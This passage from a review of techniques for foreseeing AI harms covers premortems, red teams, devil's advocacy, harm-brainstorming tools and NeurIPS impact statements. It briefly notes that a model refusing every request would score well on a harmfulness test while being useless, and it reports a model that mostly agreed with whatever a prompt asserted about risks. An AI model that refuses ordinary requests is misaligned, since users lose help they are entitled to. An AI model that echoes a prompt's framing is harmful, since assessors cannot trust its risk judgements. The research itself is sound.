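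The lack of action is weaker evidence against the full premortem procedure, because these participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, and nobody was responsible for turning their reasons into changes. Klein makes the project manager responsible for that, and Gallop, Willy and Bischoff required every team to recommend changes to the plan. Gandhi and colleagues do show that a person can become less confident without preparing any better. Confidence ratings, which several of the other trials relied on, are therefore a poor substitute for checking what people did next.

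### Long lists and frightening ones

Klein tells people to write down every reason they can think of, but a long list can be reassuring. Students became more confident after listing twelve ways to fail an exam, and there is similar evidence from people estimating work like their own. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports four experiments with software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and project managers in Norway. In each, he randomly assigned some participants to spend little time on risks and name only the most important one or few, and others to search for longer. The developers then immediately estimated how much effort a piece of software would take, and the managers judged the chance that a project to organise a conference would succeed. In all four experiments, the results supported his hypothesis that identifying more risks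 makes people more optimistic.

Jørgensen offers several explanations besides ease of recall. Working on risks may make people feel that they have them under control. People also tend to name the worst risks first, so the ones freshest in their minds when they make an estimate are fairly mild. He chose simple software in which a longer search was unlikely to reveal anything important, and he does not recommend searching less. If the clinic's sixth reason involved the chemotherapy patient, finding it would be worth some misplaced confidence.

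The participants did not assume failure, so a premortem might not have the same effect. But a round of reading out reasons probably also ends with the minor ones. A vote like the one at Savannah River might help, because it brings the worst risks back to everyone's attention before the meeting ends. Waiting until the next day to make the estimate might also help.

In some settings the last items on a list are the most alarming. *Imagining Threats*, an essay by the security writer Schneier about Jørgensen's findings, discusses a day when the US Department of Homeland Security asked science fiction writers to think of ways terrorists could attack America. Schneier argues that people asked for more and more threats start with the serious ones and move on to "movie-plot threats", which are improbable but vivid. These make people feel less in control, so the exercise leads them to overestimate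 the danger.

Schneier had no experiment to support this, but his argument is compatible with Jørgensen's results. Whatever people remember best from the end of a session, whether a forgotten password or a national catastrophe, would affect their estimates. The clinic's list would probably end with something dull, but a group imagining how an advanced AI system could be misused might well finish with the day's most dramatic story, and should judge its probability separately.

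### Premortems without a record

A team that speaks candidly in a premortem may still publish nothing. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results, or even the fact that officials had held a premortem, could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. Some participants might also use the exercise to weaken a plan, or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. A plan with very little risk may also have little benefit. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

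These precautions make sense for officials who want honest advice. If a company took them when assessing an AI system, the premortem could help its staff think of more harms, and perhaps judge them better, but leave no record for regulators or researchers. An organisation could compromise by keeping confidential who gave each reason for failure, but recording every reason and what it decided to do about it.

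### Premortem prompts for language models

Assessors can now ask a language model to do a premortem, and developers can have a model consider possible failures before it answers a user. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests the second idea under the name premortem reasoning. The prompt has the model list the harms an answer could cause, analyse the consequences, and then write an answer that avoids those harms.

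They used 2,652 harmful requests that tested whether models would respect professional ethics in finance, law and medicine. Three other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers. These are the averages for three small open-weight models:

| Instruction to the model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 3.22 |
| Reason step by step | 3.21 |
| Follow an explicit safety instruction | 2.62 |
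| List harms and consequences first | 2.19 |

Extra reasoning alone made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from what the model reasoned about. Listing specific harms also worked better than a general instruction to be safe. This resembles the finding that people give more weight to a named possibility than to a vague category.

The judges scored only the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the lists of harms. A model that refused every request would also do well on such a test, though it would be useless for drafting replies to patients. Despite the name, the prompt is about potential harms and does not assume that a failure has happened, so it does not test prospective hindsight.

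Kim and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on examples with lists of harms gave less harmful answers than models fine-tuned on the same dataset without the lists. But when they compared training on forward reasoning with training on reasoning about failures, they concluded that a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe answers, affected the balance between safety and helpfulness more than the direction of reasoning did.

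*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) includes a true premortem prompt. The paper tests whether language models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. It defines a crux as a factual question on which forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers took 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy before May 2026, and had an AI system forecast each one about 30 times. A model then compared pairs of forecasts to find the cruxes.

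Another model had to predict these cruxes from the text of the question alone, using eleven prompts. The premortem prompt instructed it to assume that the date had passed and the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, then explain how the forecast could have been too high and how it could have been too low. This version of the premortem therefore did not favour either outcome.

To score the predictions, Reber and colleagues mixed the predicted and actual cruxes together and grouped those that amounted to the same question. On average, 39.9% of the groups contained both kinds. The figure would have been 70.9% if the labels "predicted" and "actual" had been shuffled at random, so the predictions matched the actual cruxes much less well than they would have if both had come from the same pool.

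They combined the answers to all eleven prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the premortem did better or worse than the other ten. The predicting model was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the forecasting system, it could not search the web. That cannot fully explain the gap, which remained (13.4% versus 39.2%) in a second experiment on 59 basketball games, where the predicting model read the same scouting reports as the forecasters. The basketball prompts did not include a premortem, although one told the model to attack the consensus prediction.

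Every crux counted equally in these scores, so some of the missed ones may have been unimportant, and the predicted ones were not necessarily wrong. For Frontier, the model's predicted cruxes sensibly included whether the airline would keep enough cash to avoid bankruptcy. The forecasts also depended on more specific facts, including the restructuring of Spirit Airlines, a rival budget carrier, which the system had found by searching. If premortems by language models have the same weakness, one might give the clinic's manager a reasonable question about whether doctors will check the drafts, but she would still have to read old messages to discover that patients sometimes report shivering while asking about something else.

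## Red teams, assigned critics and tools that prompt for harms

A premortem lasts about an hour, and then everyone goes back to making the plan work. An organisation can go further by making it somebody's job to find faults. Red-team framing gives people a red team's task of looking for failures and possible abuse.

Red-teaming mainly changes what counts as doing a review well. A nurse asked to review the clinic's drafting tool can finish the job by reading thirty drafts and reporting that they look fine. If the manager instead asks her for three drafts that could hurt a patient, she has to find them or search hard enough to say that she can't. She will probably read for longer and pick the messages that worry her. She also needs no courage to report a dangerous draft, because the manager asked for one. Red-team framing should therefore help people both think of harms and report them.

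Assigning someone to look for harms may help less with judging them. A person who succeeds by finding harms has a reason to include doubtful ones. And because the nurse was deliberately looking for dangerous drafts, the three found are a poor guide to how many there would be in a thousand. The manager would still need a random sample of messages to estimate that.

### Considering the opposite

People can also look for faults in their own reasoning without taking on a new role. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several errors of judgement occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. For example, people tend to rate a study of the death penalty as better designed when they like its result. One remedy is for them to ask themselves whether they would have given the same rating if the same method had produced the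 opposite result.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased, probably because biased people already think they are being fair and so the instruction gives them nothing new to do.

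The method also seems to work on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the pull of a starting number on people's estimates. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

If the clinic's manager reads that a pilot of the drafting tool reduced exhaustion among doctors, she could ask whether she would have trusted the same questionnaire if it had shown more exhaustion. A doctor who fears the tool could ask the same question about a report of a missed infection. The question applies equally to evidence of benefits and harms, which is an advantage over red-team framing. But it mostly helps people judge evidence they already have, so the manager could answer it well without ever thinking of the chemotherapy patient.

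### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan it favours. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, people debate the plan against a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. In a paper on group decisions made in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk write that past research found both techniques better than expert-based approaches that involve no conflict.

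The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an appointed critic can replace someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments behind this view. Participants considered a case about compensation and read what they thought were other people's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, and a third either agreed or argued for high compensation. Some participants thought this dissenter was sincere, while others thought the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

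*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison with a sincere dissenter, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Perhaps participants had dismissed the advocate because they did not know what the advocate really believed. The 2001 study therefore tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one who believed the assigned position, one who disagreed with it, and one whose real view was unknown. It also measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate who believed the assigned position.

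Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people think harder when they face someone who believes something different, but that it is hard to have a real argument with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone dissenter, even one who is wrong, can free others to disagree with the majority.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's because the comparisons differ. A devil's advocate seems to be better than no critic, and a sincere dissenter better than a devil's advocate. Nobody can appoint a sincere dissenter, though. The clinic's manager could invite the nurse who hated the last piece of software, but if everyone likes the drafting tool, an assigned critic is the best she can do. None of these experiments measured how many real harms people foresaw, so their relevance to AI assessments is indirect.

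A critic's sincerity should also matter less when the critic can demonstrate the harm. If a nurse finds a draft reply that tells a feverish chemotherapy patient to rest, the draft is dangerous whatever she thinks of the tool. If she argues instead that doctors will gradually lose the habit of thinking through their replies, she has no such example to show, and her colleagues may decide that she is only playing her part. Assigned critics may therefore have the most influence when they warn of harms they can demonstrate.

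### What AI red teams look for

AI red teams mostly work on harms of that kind. The practice started in military war games and spread to cybersecurity before it reached AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

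Typical red teams look for misuse, in which a person gets the system to help with something dangerous, and for bad outputs, such as false or abusive text. A tester can produce an example of either in one session and send the exchange to the developer, who can try a fix and check whether the problem comes back.

Red teams are poorly suited to showing slow, social and cumulative harms. A red team at the clinic might show in an afternoon that the tool omits urgent advice when a patient mentions a symptom in passing, but it could not show that doctors will have stopped reading drafts to the end by March, or that patients who suspect a machine is answering will stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms. These harms take months and involve many people, and every exchange might look fine on its own.

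Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this gap is common. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes red teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution is suitable and robust, but says current efforts "remain narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities" in models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a similar emphasis in leading companies' safety frameworks, which concentrate more on what a model can do and how it tends to behave than on where and how people will use it. Yet many serious harms emerge only after other organisations have built the model into their products. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities agreed by AI scientists from 11 countries, calls forecasting AI's effects on society both very challenging and one of the most central goals of risk assessment.

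Ziosi and colleagues cite research on external assessments in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Such arrangements can favour quick, quantitative methods that are easy to repeat on a large scale over slower studies of how people and institutions use a system.

Some red teams test more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes work at Microsoft that imitates real attacks on complete products and covers a wide range of safety and security risks. Testing the complete product is closer to how the clinic would use its tool, because a fault may lie in the connection to patients' records rather than in the language model. But imitating attackers is unlikely to reveal harms that need no attacker, such as a doctor gradually paying less attention.

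In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent cases and research and found it unclear what "red teaming" covers and what part it should play in regulation. They think the term may be valuable as a broad label for many ways of reducing harm, but that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that look reassuring but protect nobody. They offer a list of questions to guide future exercises.

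A long red-team report is therefore good evidence that people searched for misuse, but it may leave out social harms because nobody looked for them. A wider assignment could help. The clinic's manager might ask the nurse to explain how the tool could make care worse over two years even if each reply looked acceptable. It would be harder to tell whether she had succeeded, because she would bring back an argument instead of a draft.

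### Software that supplies examples of harm

Many organisations have no red team, and the people who fill in their assessments may have no training in finding harms. Researchers have built software to help them. User studies exist for four such tools:

- Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, start from a description of a planned AI system. A language model lists the people it might affect. The software combines each group with ways the system could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant, and writes an unfinished story about each combination. Online workers or a language model complete the story with a harm.
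- Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024), in *BLIP*, use a language model to extract past harms of digital technology from news articles. Users browse short summaries, sorted by the area of life affected.
- *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that works alongside the software in which developers write instructions for a language model. It shows related news reports and AI-generated harms. The full version adds a diagram of uses, affected people and harms that developers can extend, while a "Lite" version does not.
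- Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, match a planned product with past AI incidents, drawn from a collection of 2,034. For each match, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product.

| Tool | Participants | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Judgement of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | 98 online workers; 9 professionals in interviews | Workers alone, GPT-3 alone, and both together | Kinds of harm for each affected group | Whether each harm made sense and was relevant |
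| BLIP | 9 computer scientists; 6 more in a second study | The same people's memory, then a web search; none in the second study | Distinct harms; in the second study, articles saved | Harms had to be realistic, but nobody rated severity |
| Farsight | 42 Google employees | A written guide | Number of harms | Seven raters scored likelihood and severity |
| RiskLens | 21 people with AI experience | None | Participants' ratings of their own plans | None by anyone else |

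In the BLIP study, experts working from memory listed only about 36% of the harms they eventually named. The nine participants worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality, and all had published research in their field. On average, they listed 6.11 harms from memory, added 3.88 by searching the web, and added another 7.00 with BLIP. Many also kept their first lists close to their own specialities. One participant, who had written several papers on social media and mental health, listed only health harms from memory and web searches, and added harms to privacy, the economy and free speech after opening BLIP.

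The comparison is hard to interpret because every participant used the three methods in the same order. BLIP came last, after participants had already given the obvious answers, so seven more harms is impressive. But they also spent longer on it, 10.5 minutes compared with 7.5 for memory, and they could take a harm from a summary without having thought of it.

In the second study, six doctoral students looked for harms relevant to their own projects. They saved 7.67 articles on average in about 13 minutes. One had been adding users' preferences to a model and realised that too much personalisation could be a problem. Only three of the six said they would use BLIP for future projects. A robotics researcher thought that social and economic harms were for somebody else to deal with, and even a very good list of harms will do little for a reader who thinks this way. *I Don't Think RAI Applies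 to My Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reach developers with this attitude through memorable stories of harm.

*Farsight* tested whether using the tool made people better at finding harms once they no longer had it. Participants first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or the written guide to assess software that detects abusive text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and the 14 who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. All three groups did the same tasks, so the gains cannot be explained simply by the article summariser being an easier subject.

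The participants also changed how they searched for harms. At first, most thought about the technology and how it could malfunction. Afterwards, more of them started with a person in a particular situation, such as a student using the summariser for homework. The full version of Farsight did the most to get them to consider people who never use the system.

People also listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This is weaker evidence, because the count included harms that the language model wrote and the participant accepted.

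The RiskLens study is the least informative. Each participant drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities, including completeness and confidence. People usually think a plan is better after they have spent time improving it, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much RiskLens contributed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this. Some participants' comments do suggest how past incidents can help. One had begun with a "gut feeling" and could later justify the ratings with descriptions of real cases.

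The nine professionals interviewed about AHA! first brainstormed harms on their own and then read those the software had collected. All nine pointed to sensible harms that they thought they would have missed, such as stress among content moderators. One remarked that it is easier to think of the harm done when a system wrongly accuses someone of using abusive language than the harm done when it fails to notice abuse. The chemotherapy story is an example of the second kind of harm, because the danger comes from a sentence missing from the draft.

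### Which harms language models suggest

All four tools rely on language models, so any bias in the models could end up in the assessments. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested in *LITMUS* whether GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, could distinguish relevant risks from irrelevant ones. They had a language model rewrite 200 real incidents as descriptions of planned systems, then paired each description with the risk that had materialised. They also used 120 pairs in which the risk supposedly did not apply. One paired discrimination with a car that changes lanes only when its sensors report safe distances and speeds.

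When the prompt stated that the risk applied, the model agreed for 199 of the 200 real risks but also for 32 of the 120 irrelevant ones (27%). When the prompt stated that the risk did not apply, the model disagreed for all 200 real risks and for 55 of the irrelevant ones (46%). It gave only arguments that supported its answer. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because ChatGPT invented the 120 irrelevant pairs and might have overlooked some real risks.

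A model asked about a particular risk therefore seems likely to report it. This does not show what a model would emphasise in an open assessment. None of these studies gave a model matched instructions to list benefits and harms, so they provide no evidence that language models emphasise benefits over harms.

Some evidence suggests that models produce stock harms. Pang and colleagues report that earlier attempts to generate consequences from a few examples produced rather generic results. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in a model's training data may carry over into the harms it suggests. In the AHA! experiments, GPT-3 produced more harms to people's well-being, while online workers produced more about lawsuits and reputations. Together they covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For a system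 that diagnoses disease, the workers averaged 8.2 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 averaged 7.7, and the combination reached 11.0. However, the combined lists were about twice as long, so doubling the number of answers from either source alone might have produced some of that gain.

The instructions matter as well. When an unfinished story mentioned financial strain, the completed stories contained more harms involving money and opportunities. Changing a single error into a repeated one made no significant difference, perhaps because the wording barely changed, from "a post" to "posts". A tool meant to reveal cumulative harms may have to describe explicitly how they accumulate.

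*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) gives the prompts behind another tool. The model must write one risk in fewer than ten words and assign it to one of six categories, such as discrimination or malicious use. The prompt requires specific detail, such as a complaint about résumés with non-English names rather than a vague statement about bias, which should make the results less generic. But the word limit is too short to include the tired doctor, the fluent draft and the woman who waits until morning, so the assessor would have to work out how the harm comes about.

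One way to get beyond stock harms is to draw on real events. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* fine-tunes models on news reports of AI's negative effects, partly because frameworks written by experts may omit effects on social behaviour and on particular cultures and places. But news has its own biases, and Ziosi and colleagues note that databases built from voluntary reports may contain the incidents that attracted most attention instead of the most probable or severe ones. Such databases are unlikely to include, for example, a patient who recovers after a day's delay.

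### Long lists of implausible harms

One objection to these tools is that they produce so many implausible harms that the important ones get lost. The user studies partly answer this objection. Only 7% of the 4,113 harms that AHA! collected failed the researchers' test, which required a harm to make sense, be an actual harm and be relevant to the scenario. But a very unlikely harm could pass that test. The BLIP study used a stricter test, that harms be realistic, but it still allowed trivial ones.

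*Farsight* comes closest to measuring the quality of the harms people list, because three raters scored each harm's likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced it. The average scores did not change significantly when people listed more harms. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With such noisy ratings, the study could easily have missed a real decline in quality.

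Even a sensible list takes time to read. Several of the professionals who tried AHA! worried that it replaced the work of thinking of harms with the work of reviewing them. If software listed 200 harms for the clinic and the manager spent two minutes on each, she would need almost seven hours. People may also treat the length of the list as evidence. One professional imagined telling an executive that a system had 700 legal issues in order to get a bigger budget. That number would depend mainly on how many stories the software had generated.

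The usual reply is that missing a real harm is much worse than listing a silly one. The manager can dismiss a silly harm in seconds, while overlooking the missing advice could put a patient in intensive care. This is a good argument for short or moderately long lists, but it weakens as the list grows, because someone who has just dismissed 150 silly harms may dismiss the next one without reading it properly.

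Asking for evidence can shorten the list of risks, but it can also remove real ones. Tirupathi and colleagues built a system that searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. When the prompt stated that the risk did not apply, the system raised only 11 false alarms, compared with 55 for the language model alone, but it missed 23 of the 200 real risks, while the model missed none. It also rejected the risk that a tool for forecasting house prices would perform badly, because it had found research describing very accurate forecasts. That example was based on a real incident, in which the property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after its price predictions proved inaccurate. A system like this is especially likely to reject new kinds of harm, because nobody has written about them yet.

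Software could also rank harms by severity, but one professional asked whose values the scores would reflect, and Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating such decisions. The disagreement among *Farsight*'s raters supports this advice. The clinic could have three people review the list separately and keep any harm for which at least one of them can describe a believable chain of events. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend that people think of harms themselves before consulting the software, to get practice and avoid just copying its answers.

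A long list can also make an assessment look complete when it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues cite the same warning about standard catalogues of AI risks. The lists from these four tools contain only harms, so an assessor would need to spend equal time on the benefits, as with a premortem.

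## Impact statements, assessment forms and interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers usually consider the effects of their work by writing a paragraph, with a few sentences of instructions from a conference and no red team or special software. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has changed its instructions several times, so its papers show what researchers wrote when the organisers didn't ask about effects on society, when they asked for benefits and harms, and when they asked only for harms.

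### Before anyone asked

*Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane's doctoral thesis (2021), reports a study of 100 influential papers. She and several colleagues took the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and looked for any mention that the work might do harm. They found none in 98 of the papers, including those on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video.

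These papers contained little about benefits to society either. Seventy-one justified the work without mentioning any need outside their field, and another 16 named a need but did not explain how the work would meet it. Only three made a rigorous case. Performance and efficiency were much more common themes, appearing in 87 and 73 papers respectively.

The counts still lean towards benefits, with 28 papers mentioning a social need and only two mentioning a possible harm, but they are not directly comparable. A social need is a reason for doing the research, so it fits naturally in the introduction, whereas authors had no customary place to discuss a harm. Birhane adds that authors who mentioned a practical use in the introduction rarely returned to it. For example, a paper on a faster way to train the clinic's drafting tool might mention overworked doctors in the first paragraph and discuss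 only speed in the rest.

### Asking for benefits and harms

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact and told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the longest, at 4,337 words, came with the paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. About 10% of the papers had only "not applicable" or something similar in place of a statement. That share was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

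Ashurst and colleagues compared how much attention authors gave to benefits and harms by counting synonyms of four words, excluding negated uses.

| Synonyms of | Share of statements with at least one | Average per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 4.6 |
| Negative | 80% | 3.6 |
| Strength | 60% | 1.3 |
| Limitation | 37% | 0.6 |

Synonyms of "positive" made up 56% of the positive and negative words combined. The researchers call the count a "crude proxy". It misses benefits and harms that are described without these words. An author who writes that a method could be used in hospitals probably means this as a benefit, and an author can warn of surveillance without using a synonym of "negative". Someone who uses three negative words may also have only one harm in mind. The real imbalance could therefore be larger or smaller than in the table.

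Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 randomly chosen statements from NeurIPS. Some authors discussed good and bad consequences together. Others described benefits at length and added a brief caveat, often near the end. Some mentioned only benefits, and a few of these said outright that the work had no negative effects. Still others copied NeurIPS's suggested sentence for theoretical work, which said that the research had no foreseeable societal consequence. The researchers did not count how many statements followed each pattern, so their study doesn't show which was typical.

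The brief caveats count as mentions of harm but contain almost no information. One paper described the advantages of its reinforcement-learning method, then noted that any such method might have military uses. A similar paper about the clinic's tool would describe relief for tired doctors and end by saying that any text generator can make mistakes, which is true but does not explain how a mistake would reach a patient.

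Many of the benefits were described in just as little detail. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted the topics that authors raised, and the most common was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed jobs or productivity. Authors often presented efficiency as a good thing without explaining who would gain from it. This is not a benefit story by the definition used for the clinic, because it includes no person and no good outcome for anyone. Some of the apparent enthusiasm for benefits may be authors repeating technical claims from the rest of the paper.

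An earlier, smaller study by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford examined 35 statements from papers posted online before the conference. Its title, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, suggests that harms are missing because developers do not think of them. That may be right, but readers cannot tell from a published statement whether its author failed to think of a harm or chose to leave it out.

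The statements may also reflect haste. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. People working this quickly probably write down whatever comes to mind first, so their statements are better evidence of which effects they notice spontaneously than of which they could have found by searching.

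### Asking only for harms

In 2021, NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements and no longer asked for positive impacts, but it encouraged authors to discuss negative ones. Researchers did not arrange this change, but they can study it as a natural experiment. If the surplus of benefits in 2020 had come only from the instruction to discuss both sides, it should have disappeared after the change.

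*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. Of those, 84 (36%) included positive impacts, although nobody had asked for any. Most of the 84 covered both benefits and harms, some covered only benefits, and two claimed that the benefits were greater.

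Benefits may have appeared in these statements because they came to mind easily. But an author might also have kept the previous year's format, or thought that listing only harms would misrepresent the work. For example, someone who admits that a method could help forgers has a reason to mention that it also helps doctors.

The comparison between the two years cannot separate several changes that happened together:

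- Authors could leave the statement out.
- The question concerned only harms.
- NeurIPS supplied a checklist and ethics guidelines with examples of harms.
- It became possible for the conference to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds.
- Discussion of impacts now counted towards the page limit, although authors received an extra page to make up for this and other requirements.

The comparison is especially difficult because authors could choose to write nothing. Suppose that in 2020 all 100 authors in a field wrote a statement and 60 of them discussed a harm. In 2021, the 40 with no harm to report write nothing, and so do 27 of the others. All 33 remaining statements discuss a harm. The share of statements that discuss one has risen from 60% to 100%, even though nobody has thought of a new harm and the number of papers that mention one has fallen from 60 to 33. These figures are invented,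 but the real share of papers with a statement did fall from about 90% to about 33%.

There is also no 2020 figure comparable to the 36%, because Ashurst and colleagues counted words in that year's statements, while Liu and colleagues read for meaning. To find out whether the new question reduced the attention to benefits, researchers would need to apply one coding scheme to both years.

When authors mentioned harms in 2021, they often attributed them to how other people might use their work. In 33 of the 231 statements, they wrote about malicious users, usually people making deepfakes or fake news or spying on others. In 41, they warned against using the method outside the conditions it was designed for. They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 26 statements, and had put one into practice in five. Liu and colleagues note that authors kept returning to a small set of malicious uses,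 which varied greatly in severity. AI red teams also tend to concentrate on misuse, and in both cases harms from a system that works as intended may get less attention.

NeurIPS also had ethics reviewers examine some papers, which gives a rough idea of what the authors had missed. Liu and colleagues analysed 96 reviews of 50 papers. Reviewers raised issues beyond missing paperwork in 67 of the reviews. One pointed out that marketers and police forces might want to use a paper's method for identifying people from a few of their decisions. Another worried that racists could use a voice-conversion method to harass people. Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in 64 reviews and for deletions in only six. Whenever authors replied, they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions.

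Outsiders reading a finished paper could therefore often name harms that deserved more discussion. But these papers were not typical, because an ordinary reviewer had already flagged each one as a possible concern. The reviews of another 215 papers, which the conference rejected, are not public. An author who readily accepts a suggestion may also have thought of it months earlier.

### The rules in 2026

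The counts from 2020 and 2021 cover research published before ChatGPT appeared, under rules that have since changed again. NeurIPS still requires a checklist and, according to its guidelines, rejects papers without one before review. The checklist does not count toward the nine pages of content that NeurIPS (2026) allows, but a longer discussion in the body of the paper does, which leaves less room for results.

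An author can complete the checklist without discussing any harm. NeurIPS reminds reviewers, in its reviewing guidelines for evaluations and datasets, that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This probably makes answers more honest, but it also lets authors admit they have not thought about harms without then having to do so.

ACL Rolling Review based its checklist for language research largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, which asked only about negative impacts. The ACL checklist asks about "positive or negative" impacts, so an author could apparently comply by describing only benefits.

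Comments on societal impact have become harder to count because authors may now put them anywhere in a paper. Ashurst and colleagues predicted this when NeurIPS dropped the separate section. For a new count, readers would have to go through whole papers and agree on when a remark about a method's limits becomes a remark about its effects on society.

### What researchers say about their own omissions

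Interviews can reveal what researchers thought of but left out of their published statements. In *That's important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists doing applied research at North American universities, from doctoral students to full professors. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers with industry experience across 12 companies.

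All 20 academics thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had experienced some from their own research. Yet none looked for them as a regular part of their work. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none. The reasons they and the industry researchers gave concern all three stages at which an assessment can leave out a harm.

Many industry researchers said that their organisations had a process for thinking of benefits but none for thinking of harms. One described scheduled brainstorming sessions that usually ended with a formal document about a project's positive impact. Harms came up only if somebody mentioned them in a meeting, and another researcher called such conversations "side chatter". These accounts are the clearest evidence in either study that people imagine benefits and harms unevenly, because the same people spent more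 time on benefits. But a team that holds meetings about benefits and none about harms will list more benefits even if its members find both equally easy to imagine.

Some researchers believed they had already checked for harms. All but two of the industry researchers confused effects on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. Several academics relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules stop these boards from considering a project's wider effects on society. Deng and colleagues also describe two researchers who at first could think only of malicious misuse, which they expected governments or company lawyers to prevent. Answering the questions in a draft assessment form helped both think of ways in which people might misuse their research by accident.

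A lack of information makes benefits as well as harms harder to imagine. One industry researcher worked closely with product teams, but because of confidentiality agreements, nobody could tell the researchers whether a product would use their work. Someone in that position can hardly describe a benefit, such as a tired doctor going home earlier, let alone a harm, such as a patient waiting until morning.

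Some researchers had considered the possibility of harm and dismissed it. Do and colleagues found that academics tended to treat good intentions as a reason to expect less harm. One academic, whose research aimed to reduce an existing problem, saw little sense in worrying about the negative consequences of that research. This resembles the affect heuristic, in which liking a technology makes its risks seem smaller. Expecting less harm from well-intentioned work can also be reasonable, since a project designed to protect people is probably safer on average than one designed without thought for them.

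Academics also doubted that anyone would use their prototypes. One argued that people who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale would choose another model. Another had expected little interest in a demonstration of a language system, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The researcher spent nights repairing the system and answering critics, and eventually issued a public disclaimer. The expectation was probably right for the average project, since most prototypes attract no such attention.

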